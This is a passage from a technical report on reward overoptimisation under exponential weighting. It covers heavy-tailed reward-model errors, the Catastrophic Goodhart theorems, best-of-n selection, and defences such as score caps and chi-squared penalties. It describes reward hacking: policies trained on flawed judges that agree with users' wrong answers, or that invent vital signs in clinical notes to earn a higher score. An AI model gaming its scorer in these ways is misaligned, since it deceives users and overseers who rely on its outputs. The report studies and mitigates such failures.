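Dandapanthula and colleagues also calculated the effect for a real model and real judges. The language model Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The researchers gave it the relevant facts, so it was nearly always right. They allowed only two outputs, the right answer and the user's, so they could compute the tilted policy exactly instead of training it. They told two judges, the same model and a smaller one with 9 billion parameters, to reward agreement with the user. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on 58 questions.

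| Judge | No weighting | β = 1 | β = 1/2 | β = 1/4 | β = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 3.1 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 37.7 | 89.5 |
| 9 billion parameters | 3.1 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 45.0 | 92.0 |

With correct scores, the figure at β = 1/4 would have been 0.06%. The researchers built the flaw into the judges on purpose, so the experiment can't show how common such flaws are. But this one would be hard to find from ordinary samples. The unweighted model gave wrong answers so rarely that checking both answers to every question took more than 14,000 draws on average.

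In their second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. A larger model scored the notes for completeness, using a rubric that gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. A third model had first revised the rubric after seeing eight ordinary notes with reference ratings. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so eight notes were unlikely to show the problem clearly.

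After 128 updates of pairwise training with DPO against the revised judge, 19.8% of notes contained that many inventions. The completeness score rose, while quality on the reference scale fell from 0.651 to 0.563. Envelope sampling, which revises the rubric using notes chosen to include what training would favour, reduced the share of notes with that many inventions to 1.0%. The reference ratings came from GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, because physicians couldn't review thousands of notes. DPO also only approximates the tilted policy. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism more than any particular number from the formula.

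### Light and heavy tails

A learned reward model makes errors of many sizes, and a sample's exponential weight grows quickly with the size of its error. What the policy learns therefore depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Assume for now that an output's error e is independent of its true reward r, so knowing r gives no information about e. Since exp((r + e)/β) is exp(r/β) times exp(e/β), weighting then tilts the distributions of r and e separately.

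If quality and error are both normal, with standard deviations s_r and s_e, their averages rise by s_r²/β and s_e²/β, as with random noise. The ratio of these increases is the same at every temperature, so lowering β never reduces the true reward. But at a given KL divergence, the flawed scorer achieves only a fraction s_r/√(s_r² + s_e²) of the improvement that a perfect one would, or 71% when the standard deviations are equal.

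If quality and error are jointly normal, exponential weighting leaves their covariance unchanged, so the average true reward rises or falls linearly as 1/β grows. Correlation between quality and error affects only the slope of that line. The true reward can rise and then fall only if the distribution isn't jointly normal, for example because it includes rare outputs that the reward model badly overrates.

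Now suppose that the error is positive with an exponential tail of scale s, so that its density is exp(−e/s)/s. The error's contribution to the normaliser Z is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{e}{\beta}\right)\right] = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{s}\exp\left(\frac{e}{\beta}-\frac{e}{s}\right)de = \frac{\beta}{\beta - s} \quad \text{if } \beta > s$$

If β ≤ s, the weights grow at least as fast as the errors become rare, so the integral is infinite and the tilted policy does not exist. With s = 0.5 and normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1, the target changes as follows:

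| β | Rise in average quality | Average error | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.51 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 48 |
| 0.5 or less | No target exists | | |

Quality can rise by at most 2 here, while the average error grows without limit as β approaches 0.5. Almost all of the KL divergence in the fourth row comes from giving more weight to samples that the reward model overrates.

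A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as with power laws and lognormal distributions. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every β, so raising the temperature cannot produce a valid target distribution. A finite batch still produces finite weights, but the estimate of Z does not converge as the batch grows, and in a large enough batch the weight goes to the output with the largest error.

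Choosing β from a KL budget also fails, because that method minimises g(β), which contains log Z and is now infinite for every β. The minimum of g is the highest average proxy reward that a policy can reach within the budget, so even a tiny KL budget does not limit the average proxy reward.

### The catastrophic Goodhart theorems

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by constructing such a policy. They choose a high threshold t and rescale the probabilities of all outputs scoring above t so that they sum to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward rises by at least about c, because outputs scoring above t now appear c/t of the time. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. If the reward has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

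For example, let the score exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The average score is 1.5. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new policy produces outputs above the threshold 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. Its average score is 16.5 and its KL divergence is 0.15. Raising t to one million leaves the average score at 16.5 but reduces the divergence to 0.0003. With exponentially distributed scores of scale 1, a gain of 10 by the same method requires a divergence of about 10, and raising the threshold doesn't reduce it.

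The paper has six theorems, with different assumptions. In the table, "score" is the proxy reward and "quality" is the true reward.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores under the reference are heavy-tailed with a finite average | For any target score and any KL limit, some distribution exceeds the score within the limit |
| 2 | Scores under the reference are light-tailed | A KL limit also limits the average score, and the gain vanishes as the KL goes to zero |
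| 3 | As in 1, for a policy that adds one token at a time and whose score depends only on the finished text | Some such policy does what theorem 1 describes |
| 4 | Quality and error are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and scores vary continuously | The tilted policy's average quality grows without limit as β falls to zero |
| 5 | Quality and error are independent, error is subexponential, and quality has a finite average and a much lighter tail | Among outputs scoring above a threshold, average quality returns to the reference average as the threshold rises |
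| 6 | Quality and error are independent, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has a finite average and no upper limit | Among outputs scoring above a threshold, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises |

Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, usually only one of them is large. In theorem 5, an extreme score therefore almost always comes from an ordinary output with an extreme error.

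The first three theorems don't need independence, and together they give the result in the paper's title. If quality is light-tailed and errors make the score heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the KL divergence goes to zero, and quality ends up no better than before training.

Theorem 4 follows quickly from independence, since the weighting then tilts quality separately from the error, as in the normal example. As stated, though, the theorem covers errors with exponential tails, which Kwa and colleagues count as light, and with such errors the tilted policy doesn't exist once β reaches s. The theorem needs errors whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential.

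These results also show only that the harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that the low-KL policies are only one family among many with very high scores. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case quality might improve too. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold it at a fixed value. Under such training, once the average score is large, the policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme while lowering quality everywhere else.

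### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normally distributed. The Starling scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, because one outlier hinted at a heavy tail but another statistical check didn't. The Llama texts are better evidence, because training doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

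Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for finding jailbreaks. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average score less than 0.03 higher. If the tails were heavy, exploits of this kind would require much less KL divergence. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

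The evidence is limited. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about outputs that occur once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Both reward models are also small by current standards.

The heavy-tail theorems assume unbounded scores, but real scores are bounded. A model with a limited context can score only finitely many texts, so the scores have a maximum and Z is finite at every temperature. Kwa and colleagues accept this in a footnote. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its maximum.

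Bounding the reward guarantees that a target exists, but the target may still be terrible. For example, if scores exceed x with probability 1/x³ and are clipped at 100, one output in a million is at the limit and seven in eight score below 2. At β = 5, one extra point raises a weight by only 22%, so the weighting hardly distinguishes ordinary outputs, but the outputs at the limit get more than 80% of the probability. Scores in the rare-bad-output model are also bounded, at 0 and 2, and bad outputs still ended up with 75% of the probability. To be safe, the bound has to be small compared with β log(1/ε), where ε is the share of overrated outputs.

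Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which light tails don't help without it. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other outputs have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the scorer is unbiased. But the highest scores now belong to middling outputs with lucky errors, and the average quality of the selected outputs stays bounded however strong the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0. Working it through gives 1, the top of the middling range, which doesn't affect the argument.)

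If the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward would keep rising, but experiments have found that it falls. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on the true reward. An output may score too high because of features that also make it worse, such as the invented vital signs in the clinical notes.

### Overoptimisation measured in training

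Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in 2022. Because true human preferences are too expensive to collect for every policy, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its labels. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

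Later work, reviewed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), has found similar curves for other methods. DPO has no separate reward model, but it shows the same decline at high KL divergence, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the training data. Retraining the reward model between rounds slows the decline, but each round gains less than the last. Reward models that reason in words before scoring do better on validation tests than those that answer directly, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when they are used to train a policy. This fits the rare-bad-output model, since a validation test measures errors on ordinary outputs.

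The survey calls overoptimisation "a structural guarantee" for flawed scorers, which is too strong. With independent normal errors, the true reward never falls, and a scorer that adds the same constant to every output causes no harm. Whether the true reward falls depends on where the errors are.

The KL divergence alone doesn't predict the damage either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports training runs on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. In this report's terms, the target is then proportional to exp(r̂/β), with no reference policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, while the other two showed no immediate collapse at similar KL divergences. According to the paper, the bonus is fragile because it increases whenever an output becomes less likely and does nothing to keep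 the policy near the reference, whereas a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away.

Wahi uses an example with three equally likely outputs, one of them overrated, to show why distance from the original policy can mislead. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% gives a KL divergence of 0.28, but can lower the overrated output's probability from 33% to 15%. A different change, with a divergence of only 0.013, can raise it from 33% to 40%.

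*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for policies and scorers of several sizes, but warns that the plots are not a fitted law. Some of the recorded divergences are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the original processing of the values can't be fully reconstructed.

Aouad and colleagues ask how far the policy can usefully move, given the amount of preference data behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The data consist of M pairwise comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. For any policy with an average KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward over the reference is at most

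$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K part is the bound for normal rewards from the earlier section on choosing β. The M part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. So the most a policy can do is find the best of the relevant responses. The expected maximum of N normal values is at most about σ√(2 log N) above their mean, and here N is at most about 2pM.

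To test the formula, they drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against the proxies by best-of-n or by tilting the policy. The formula's general shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The tilting runs are the measurements closest to exponential weighting, though the gold reward is itself a model's estimate.

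Because of the logarithm, more data raises the ceiling slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, doubling the data raises it by less than 3%. If only one response in 1,000 is relevant to a prompt, more KL divergence stops being useful at log(601), or 6.4. For normal scores, that corresponds to a β of about 0.28 times their standard deviation, and a lower β can only add risk. This is a rough guide to where the danger begins, because developers can't easily measure p and the calculation leaves out what a reward model learns about one response from comparisons between others.

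## Using the weights to select outputs without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the exp(reward) weights to choose among its outputs for each prompt. The scorer's errors still affect the choice, but selection can only return an output the model produced, so the number of samples per prompt limits both the benefit and the damage.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n works as follows.

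1. Draw n outputs independently from the reference policy.
2. Score each one and compute its weight, exp(r/β).
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all n weights.
4. Return one output at random, using these shares as probabilities.

If β is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the method returns a random sample, so its outputs follow the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the highest-scoring sample gets all the weight, and the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. If β stays fixed while n grows, the outputs approach the tilted policy.

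*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives the exact probability of returning an output y:

$$P_n(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{\exp(r(y)/\beta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\exp(r(y_i)/\beta)}\right]$$

Here the y_i are the other n − 1 samples. This formula divides by the average weight in a batch that contains y, whereas the tilted policy would divide by Z. An output with a very large weight raises that average, so soft best-of-n returns it less often than the tilted policy would.

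For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the average reward falls short of the tilted policy's by at most a fraction M/(M + n), where M is exp(1/β)/Z − 1. The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the n-sample version is at most log(1 + V/n), where V is the relative variance of the weights (see the section on finite samples). Both bounds shrink roughly as 1/n for large n.

Suppose a model passes a test 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. At β = 0.5, the tilted policy passes 45% of the time, M is 3.5, and V is 1.4.

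| Samples | Pass rate | Shortfall in reward: actual, limit | KL divergence: actual, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 78%, 78% | 0.41, 0.86 |
| 4 | 25% | 44%, 47% | 0.09, 0.29 |
| 16 | 39% | 14%, 18% | 0.008, 0.08 |
| 64 | 44% | 3%, 5% | 0.0005, 0.02 |

The bound on the reward is close to the actual value, but the KL bound is far too loose at larger n. The paper argues that the KL error can't shrink faster than 1/n in general. In this example it does, falling by factors of about 12 and then 17 as n quadruples twice, so it is safer to treat 1/n only as an upper bound on the error.

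Selecting good samples is harder when outputs are long. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's coin example, selecting among whole sequences of 100 tosses needs about 3,700 sequences to reach 70% heads, while choosing the better of two tosses at each position gives 75% heads with 200 tosses in total. Doing the same for a language model would mean scoring every step of an unfinished reply, which takes a lot of compute, and unlike coin tosses, the steps of a reply aren't independent.

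### Best-of-n and the order of the scores

Best-of-n has no temperature and, as noted earlier, uses only the order of the scores. If no two outputs tie, an output at quantile u becomes n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence from the reference is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs. That average is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n, so

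$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.2 for eight samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Earlier papers treated it as exact for language models too. Wahi credits Beirami and colleagues (2025) with showing that it is an upper bound, since ties make the true divergence smaller. For example, with a pass/fail reward and a 10% pass rate, the divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3, however large n is.

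Ignoring the gaps between scores gives worse results when the scores are right. In the four-response example, best-of-8 has an average score of 1.43 and a KL divergence of 1.03. The tilted policy at β = 1 has a higher average score, 1.56, and a lower divergence, 0.76, because its weights reflect the large gap between the scores 2 and 4.

### Why few samples limit rare mistakes

An output's chance of appearing among n samples is at most n times its reference probability, so neither form of selection can raise its probability beyond that, however high its score. Exact tilting has no such cap, so a large enough error in its score can give one rare output almost all the probability.

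In the earlier example with one overrated output in 1,000, the tilted policy at β = 1/4 produces bad outputs 75% of the time. Soft best-of-n at the same temperature produces them less than 1% of the time with eight samples, about 9% with 100 and about 51% with 1,000. The cap doesn't help against common mistakes, because if one output in ten is bad, eight samples will usually include at least one.

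Best-of-n is further protected because it ignores the gaps between scores. Suppose again that the fourth response in the running example scores 4 but has a true reward of 0.

| n | Average score | Average true reward | Probability of the overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 8 | 1.43 | 1.12 | 8% |
| 23 | 2.11 | 1.28 | 21% |
| 100 | 3.26 | 0.73 | 63% |
| 300 | 3.90 | 0.10 | 95% |

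With the same flawed scores, exact tilting never raises the true reward above 0.57. Best-of-n reaches 1.28 because the overrated response's two-point lead over the next one doesn't make it any more likely to be selected. The true reward still declines once n is large enough for that response to appear in most batches.

### Best-of-Poisson

The strength of best-of-n changes in steps, because n must be a whole number. Going from one sample to two raises the average quantile of the returned output from 0.50 to 0.67. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) smooth out these steps by making n random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples.

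For the winner to be below quantile u, every sample must be below u. The first sample is there with probability u, and all the extra ones with probability exp(−μ(1 − u)). Differentiating the product of these two probabilities gives the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u:

$$(1+\mu u)\exp\big(-\mu(1-u)\big)$$

The exponential part is, apart from a constant factor, the weight for a quantile reward at β = 1/μ. The factor in front changes more slowly, so the result is close to a tilted policy. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same average quantile by at most 0.007. When μ = 10, which means 11 samples on average, the average quantile is 0.91. The tilted policy reaches the same average at β = 0.09.

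Ordinary best-of-n comes nearly as close to the tilted policy. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 from the original model, compared with 0.62 for the tilted policy with the same average quantile. The main practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that its strength can be set to any positive value. It also matches the tilted policy only when the rewards are quantiles, so a developer who wants the gaps between raw scores to matter still needs soft best-of-n.

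### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

In the table above, the true reward peaked at n = 23, but a developer who sees only the proxy scores can't tell where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure, HedgeTune, finds it using some trusted scores.

1. Collect proxy scores and trusted scores for a set of outputs. The trusted scores can come from a stronger model that costs too much to run on every reply.
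2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u.
3. For a trial strength, estimate how fast the average true reward would change if selection became slightly stronger.
4. Adjust the strength until this rate is zero. For best-of-n, round to a whole number.

For best-of-n, the rate in step 3 is the average of the true reward times (1/n + log u) over the selected outputs, where u is an output's quantile. The term in parentheses is positive for high quantiles and negative for low ones, so the rate is positive as long as the highest-ranked outputs tend to have the highest true reward. For soft best-of-n, the rate depends on the covariance between score and true reward within each batch, much like the covariance rule for exact tilting.

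Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the proxy percentile written as a fraction. This reward is highest at the 92nd percentile and zero at the top. If we scale its maximum to 1, the average true reward under best-of-n is 0.19 for one sample, 0.68 for 12 or 13, and 0.27 for 100.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson gets stronger, but this claim is too strong. Suppose the good outputs form a large cluster near the 70th percentile and another, a tenth of the size, near the 99th. The average true reward under best-of-n then peaks at n = 3, falls until n = 11 and rises again until about n = 100. A search that stops at the first peak would miss the higher one, so developers should check several widely spaced strengths. For soft best-of-n,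 Khalaf and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't hold, and they report numerical instability in the search.

The first test of the methods used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, written by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. One reward model's scores were treated as the true reward. The proxy reward matched them except at the top of the range, where it reversed their order. As the number of samples, n, grew, the true reward rose and then fell for both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature beat best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50.

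A more realistic test used 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a larger "gold" reward model, and in half the cases they corrupted 25% of the labels. Where the gold reward declined at large n, tuning n or β avoided the decline. Some proxies were so poor that the best choice was no selection. Both tests treated a reward model's scores as the true rewards and had many of them, so they don't show how well tuning works with a few hundred human ratings.

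### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the rise and fall for problems with checkable answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. When n is very large, only the extreme scores matter, so the result depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. Together, the small-n and large-n conditions give four patterns.

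| | Correct answers have the heavier upper tail | Incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers usually score higher | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers usually score higher | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions. The highest of n normal scores is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the group with the wider spread gains more as n grows. If incorrect answers have the lower mean and the wider spread, they start behind and eventually overtake. Setting the two maxima equal gives

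$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w are those of the incorrect ones. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, the turn comes near n = 260. The estimate is very sensitive to the spreads. A spread gap of 0.5 puts the turn at about 7, and a gap of 0.2 puts it at about 270,000.

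Yano and colleagues say that n* indicates the scale of the turn, not the exact best number of samples. The two can differ greatly. If half of all answers are correct and the spreads are 1 and 1.3, direct calculation shows that accuracy starts at 50%, peaks at about 71% near n = 15, and falls to 64% by n = 260. It drops below 50% only after several thousand samples.

The same competition occurs under exact exponential weighting. For normal scores, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

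$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\beta}-\frac{\sigma_w^2-\sigma_c^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

In this example, the tilted policy's accuracy peaks at 67% when β = 0.69. As β decreases further, accuracy falls back to 50% at β = 0.35 and then to 18% at β = 0.25.

To see how often this happens, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, incorrect answers also had the wider spread, which is the condition for an eventual decline. But the predicted decline assumes that scores follow a normal distribution far into the tail. In one set of maths problems, a normal distribution passed a test of fit for 47% of the sets of correct-answer scores, while a skewed distribution with adjustable tails passed for 81%.

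A stopping rule based on the formula needs no correctness labels. After each new answer, the method fits two normal distributions to the scores so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It stops sampling once there are at least 32 answers, the distribution with the lower mean is the wider one, and n has reached the estimated n*. The table gives accuracy in percent for 32 samples, 8,192 samples, and a budget of 8,192 samples with early stopping.

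| Reward model | All problems | Problems where selection eventually did harm | Samples saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6, 37.3, 37.3 | 15.8, 3.7, 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1, 37.5, 37.6 | 25.2, 17.9, 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5, 39.5, 39.4 | 15.7, 4.9, 8.6 | 28% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5, 34.3, 35.0 | 19.0, 5.7, 11.6 | 32% |

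Overall accuracy was still higher at 8,192 samples than at 32, so the harm was limited to some problems. On those problems, early stopping recovered only part of the loss, and stopping at 32 would have been better. The rule's clearest benefit is that it uses a fifth to a third fewer samples with almost no loss in overall accuracy. Taking 256 times as many samples also raised accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. Yano and colleagues caution that the rule may not suit problems where the scores don't separate into two groups, and that they haven't extended the theory to open-ended tasks.

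### When to select and when to train

Selection needs only samples and scores, so it works even when the developer can't change the model's parameters. However, it requires several samples for every prompt, whereas a trained model can answer with one. Suppose a training run takes as much compute as generating a million replies. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra replies per prompt, so it exceeds that amount after about 67,000 prompts, not counting the compute used for scoring. Selection therefore takes less compute for a small number of difficult prompts, or when the scorer will soon change, and training takes less for a heavily used service with a stable scorer.

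Training also has an advantage when good outputs are rare, because selection has to search for them again on every new prompt. Wahi notes that changing the parameters can make a very unlikely behaviour common and reusable across prompts. Training can do the same for exploits.

Selection is much easier to reverse than training. The developer can change β, n or the scorer before the next prompt, while a trained model has to be retrained or replaced with an earlier copy. A reviewer can also inspect the rejected candidates and compare their scores with that of the selected output. Mistakes can still persist without training if the developer keeps a badly tuned temperature or a flawed scorer.

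Soft best-of-n approximates the same tilted policy as weighted fine-tuning, so a developer can use it to preview the effect of a temperature before training. But the preview will understate rare errors because a small batch seldom contains them.

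## Limiting and detecting the harm from wrong high scores

Developers can correct high scores they know are wrong. Most defences have to work without that knowledge, so they also reduce some of the benefit of high scores that are right.

### Capping the score

The simplest defence is to replace every score above some level c with c before exponentiating. In the running example, the fourth response scores 4 but has a true reward of 0. At β = 0.5, capping scores at 2 lowers its probability from 86% to 10% and raises the average true reward from 0.18 to 1.18. This produces the same weights as clipping them at exp(c/β) to reduce variance, but here c is the highest score the developer trusts.

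If the fourth response's score of 4 is correct, the same cap lowers the average true reward from 3.63 to 1.59. The cap gains 1.00 when the score is wrong and loses 2.04 when it is right, so it helps on average only if the score is wrong more than about two-thirds of the time. Raising β to 1 without a cap is slightly worse than the cap if the score is right (1.56) and much worse if it is wrong (0.57), because a higher temperature also makes the weights of the lower-scored responses more equal, even though their scores are correct.

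A sensible cap is the highest level at which people have verified the scores. In the earlier case, one output in 1,000 is bad and scores 2 points above the good ones, so bad outputs get 75% of the weight at β = 1/4. Capping scores at 1 point above the good outputs reduces this to 5%, and capping them at half a point above reduces it to 0.7%.

A cap stops an overrated output from scoring higher than the best correctly scored ones, but the output still ties with them. In the four-response example with the cap, the fourth response is ten times as likely as before training, and repeated rounds would raise its probability to 20%. The log-sigmoid and quantile transformations, which compress high scores gradually, have the same limitation.

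### A penalty that grows faster

Another option is to leave the scores alone and penalise large increases in probability more heavily. The KL penalty uses the logarithm of π/π_ref, which grows slowly, so making an output 1,000 times as likely adds a penalty of only 6.9β per unit of probability. The chi-squared penalty (the Pearson penalty from the discussion of other weights) is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy. The objective is then the average score minus α times this penalty, where α sets the penalty's strength.

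By the same reasoning as for the KL penalty, r̂(y) − απ(y)/π_ref(y) must equal the same constant λ for every output that the best policy keeps, which gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\alpha}\right)$$

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Weights now grow linearly with the score, and outputs that score below λ get zero weight.

In the running example with α = 0.1, λ is 0.9 and the chi-squared policy gives the four responses probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.44 and 0.31, for an average score of 2.37. Exponential weighting reaches the same average at β = 0.76 by giving the overrated response 47% of the probability. The average true reward is 1.13 with the chi-squared penalty and 0.50 with exponential weights. However, the chi-squared policy never produces the first response, which made up 70% of the original model's output. Its KL divergence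 from the reference is also higher, at 2.12 against 1.70.

The rarity of bad outputs gives much more protection under the chi-squared penalty than under exponential weighting. Under exponential weighting, the temperature at which bad outputs get half the probability depends on the logarithm of their frequency. With the chi-squared penalty, the corresponding α is roughly proportional to their frequency. If bad outputs score 2 points too high relative to the good ones, α has to fall to 0.004 before they get half the probability when one output in 1,000 is bad, and to 0.000004 when one in a million is.

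### Why chi-squared fits the problem

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure of distance for a learned reward. Developers can measure a reward model's error on ordinary samples, and they want to know how large the error will be on the trained policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\hat r - r|\big] \le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2\right]$$

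The coverage coefficient C is one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. It is 1 for the reference policy and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference rarely produces.

In the case with one bad output in 1,000, the mean squared error on ordinary samples is 0.009, which looks excellent. At β = 1/4, C is 561, and the bound on the average error is 2.25 points. The actual average error is also 2.25.

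In a large weighted sample, C equals N divided by the effective sample size, so a chi-squared penalty penalizes a small effective sample size.

The penalty also fits the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). Under that definition, a score is a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and training on it is reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under typical human driving, but a policy trained on it can do worse than typical human drivers.

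With linear weights, a correlated proxy can't cause this. If no output scores below λ, then π/π_ref − 1 equals the score minus its reference average, divided by α. Multiplying by the true reward and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r,\hat r)}{\alpha}$$

The covariance is over ordinary samples, so a developer can measure it before training. With exponential weights, the relevant covariance is over the tilted policy's samples, and it can change sign as the weighting gets stronger. In the running example, the formula holds for α of 0.37 or more, where the true reward reaches 1.11. Below that, the policy gives some outputs zero probability and the formula no longer applies. The true reward peaks at 1.14 near α = 0.07 and falls to zero by α = 0.02, when the fourth response has all the probability. A chi-squared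 penalty that is too weak therefore fails in the same way as a temperature that is too low.

### χPO

Huang and colleagues turn the idea into χPO, a training method that changes one line of DPO. At the KL optimum, the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. DPO therefore replaces the reward with this expression and fits the policy directly to people's choices between pairs of responses.

A pure chi-squared penalty doesn't allow this substitution. Every output below the threshold has probability zero, so nobody can recover its reward from its probability. The solution is to add a KL penalty of the same strength α, which keeps every probability positive. The reward then equals

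$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right) + \text{constant}$$

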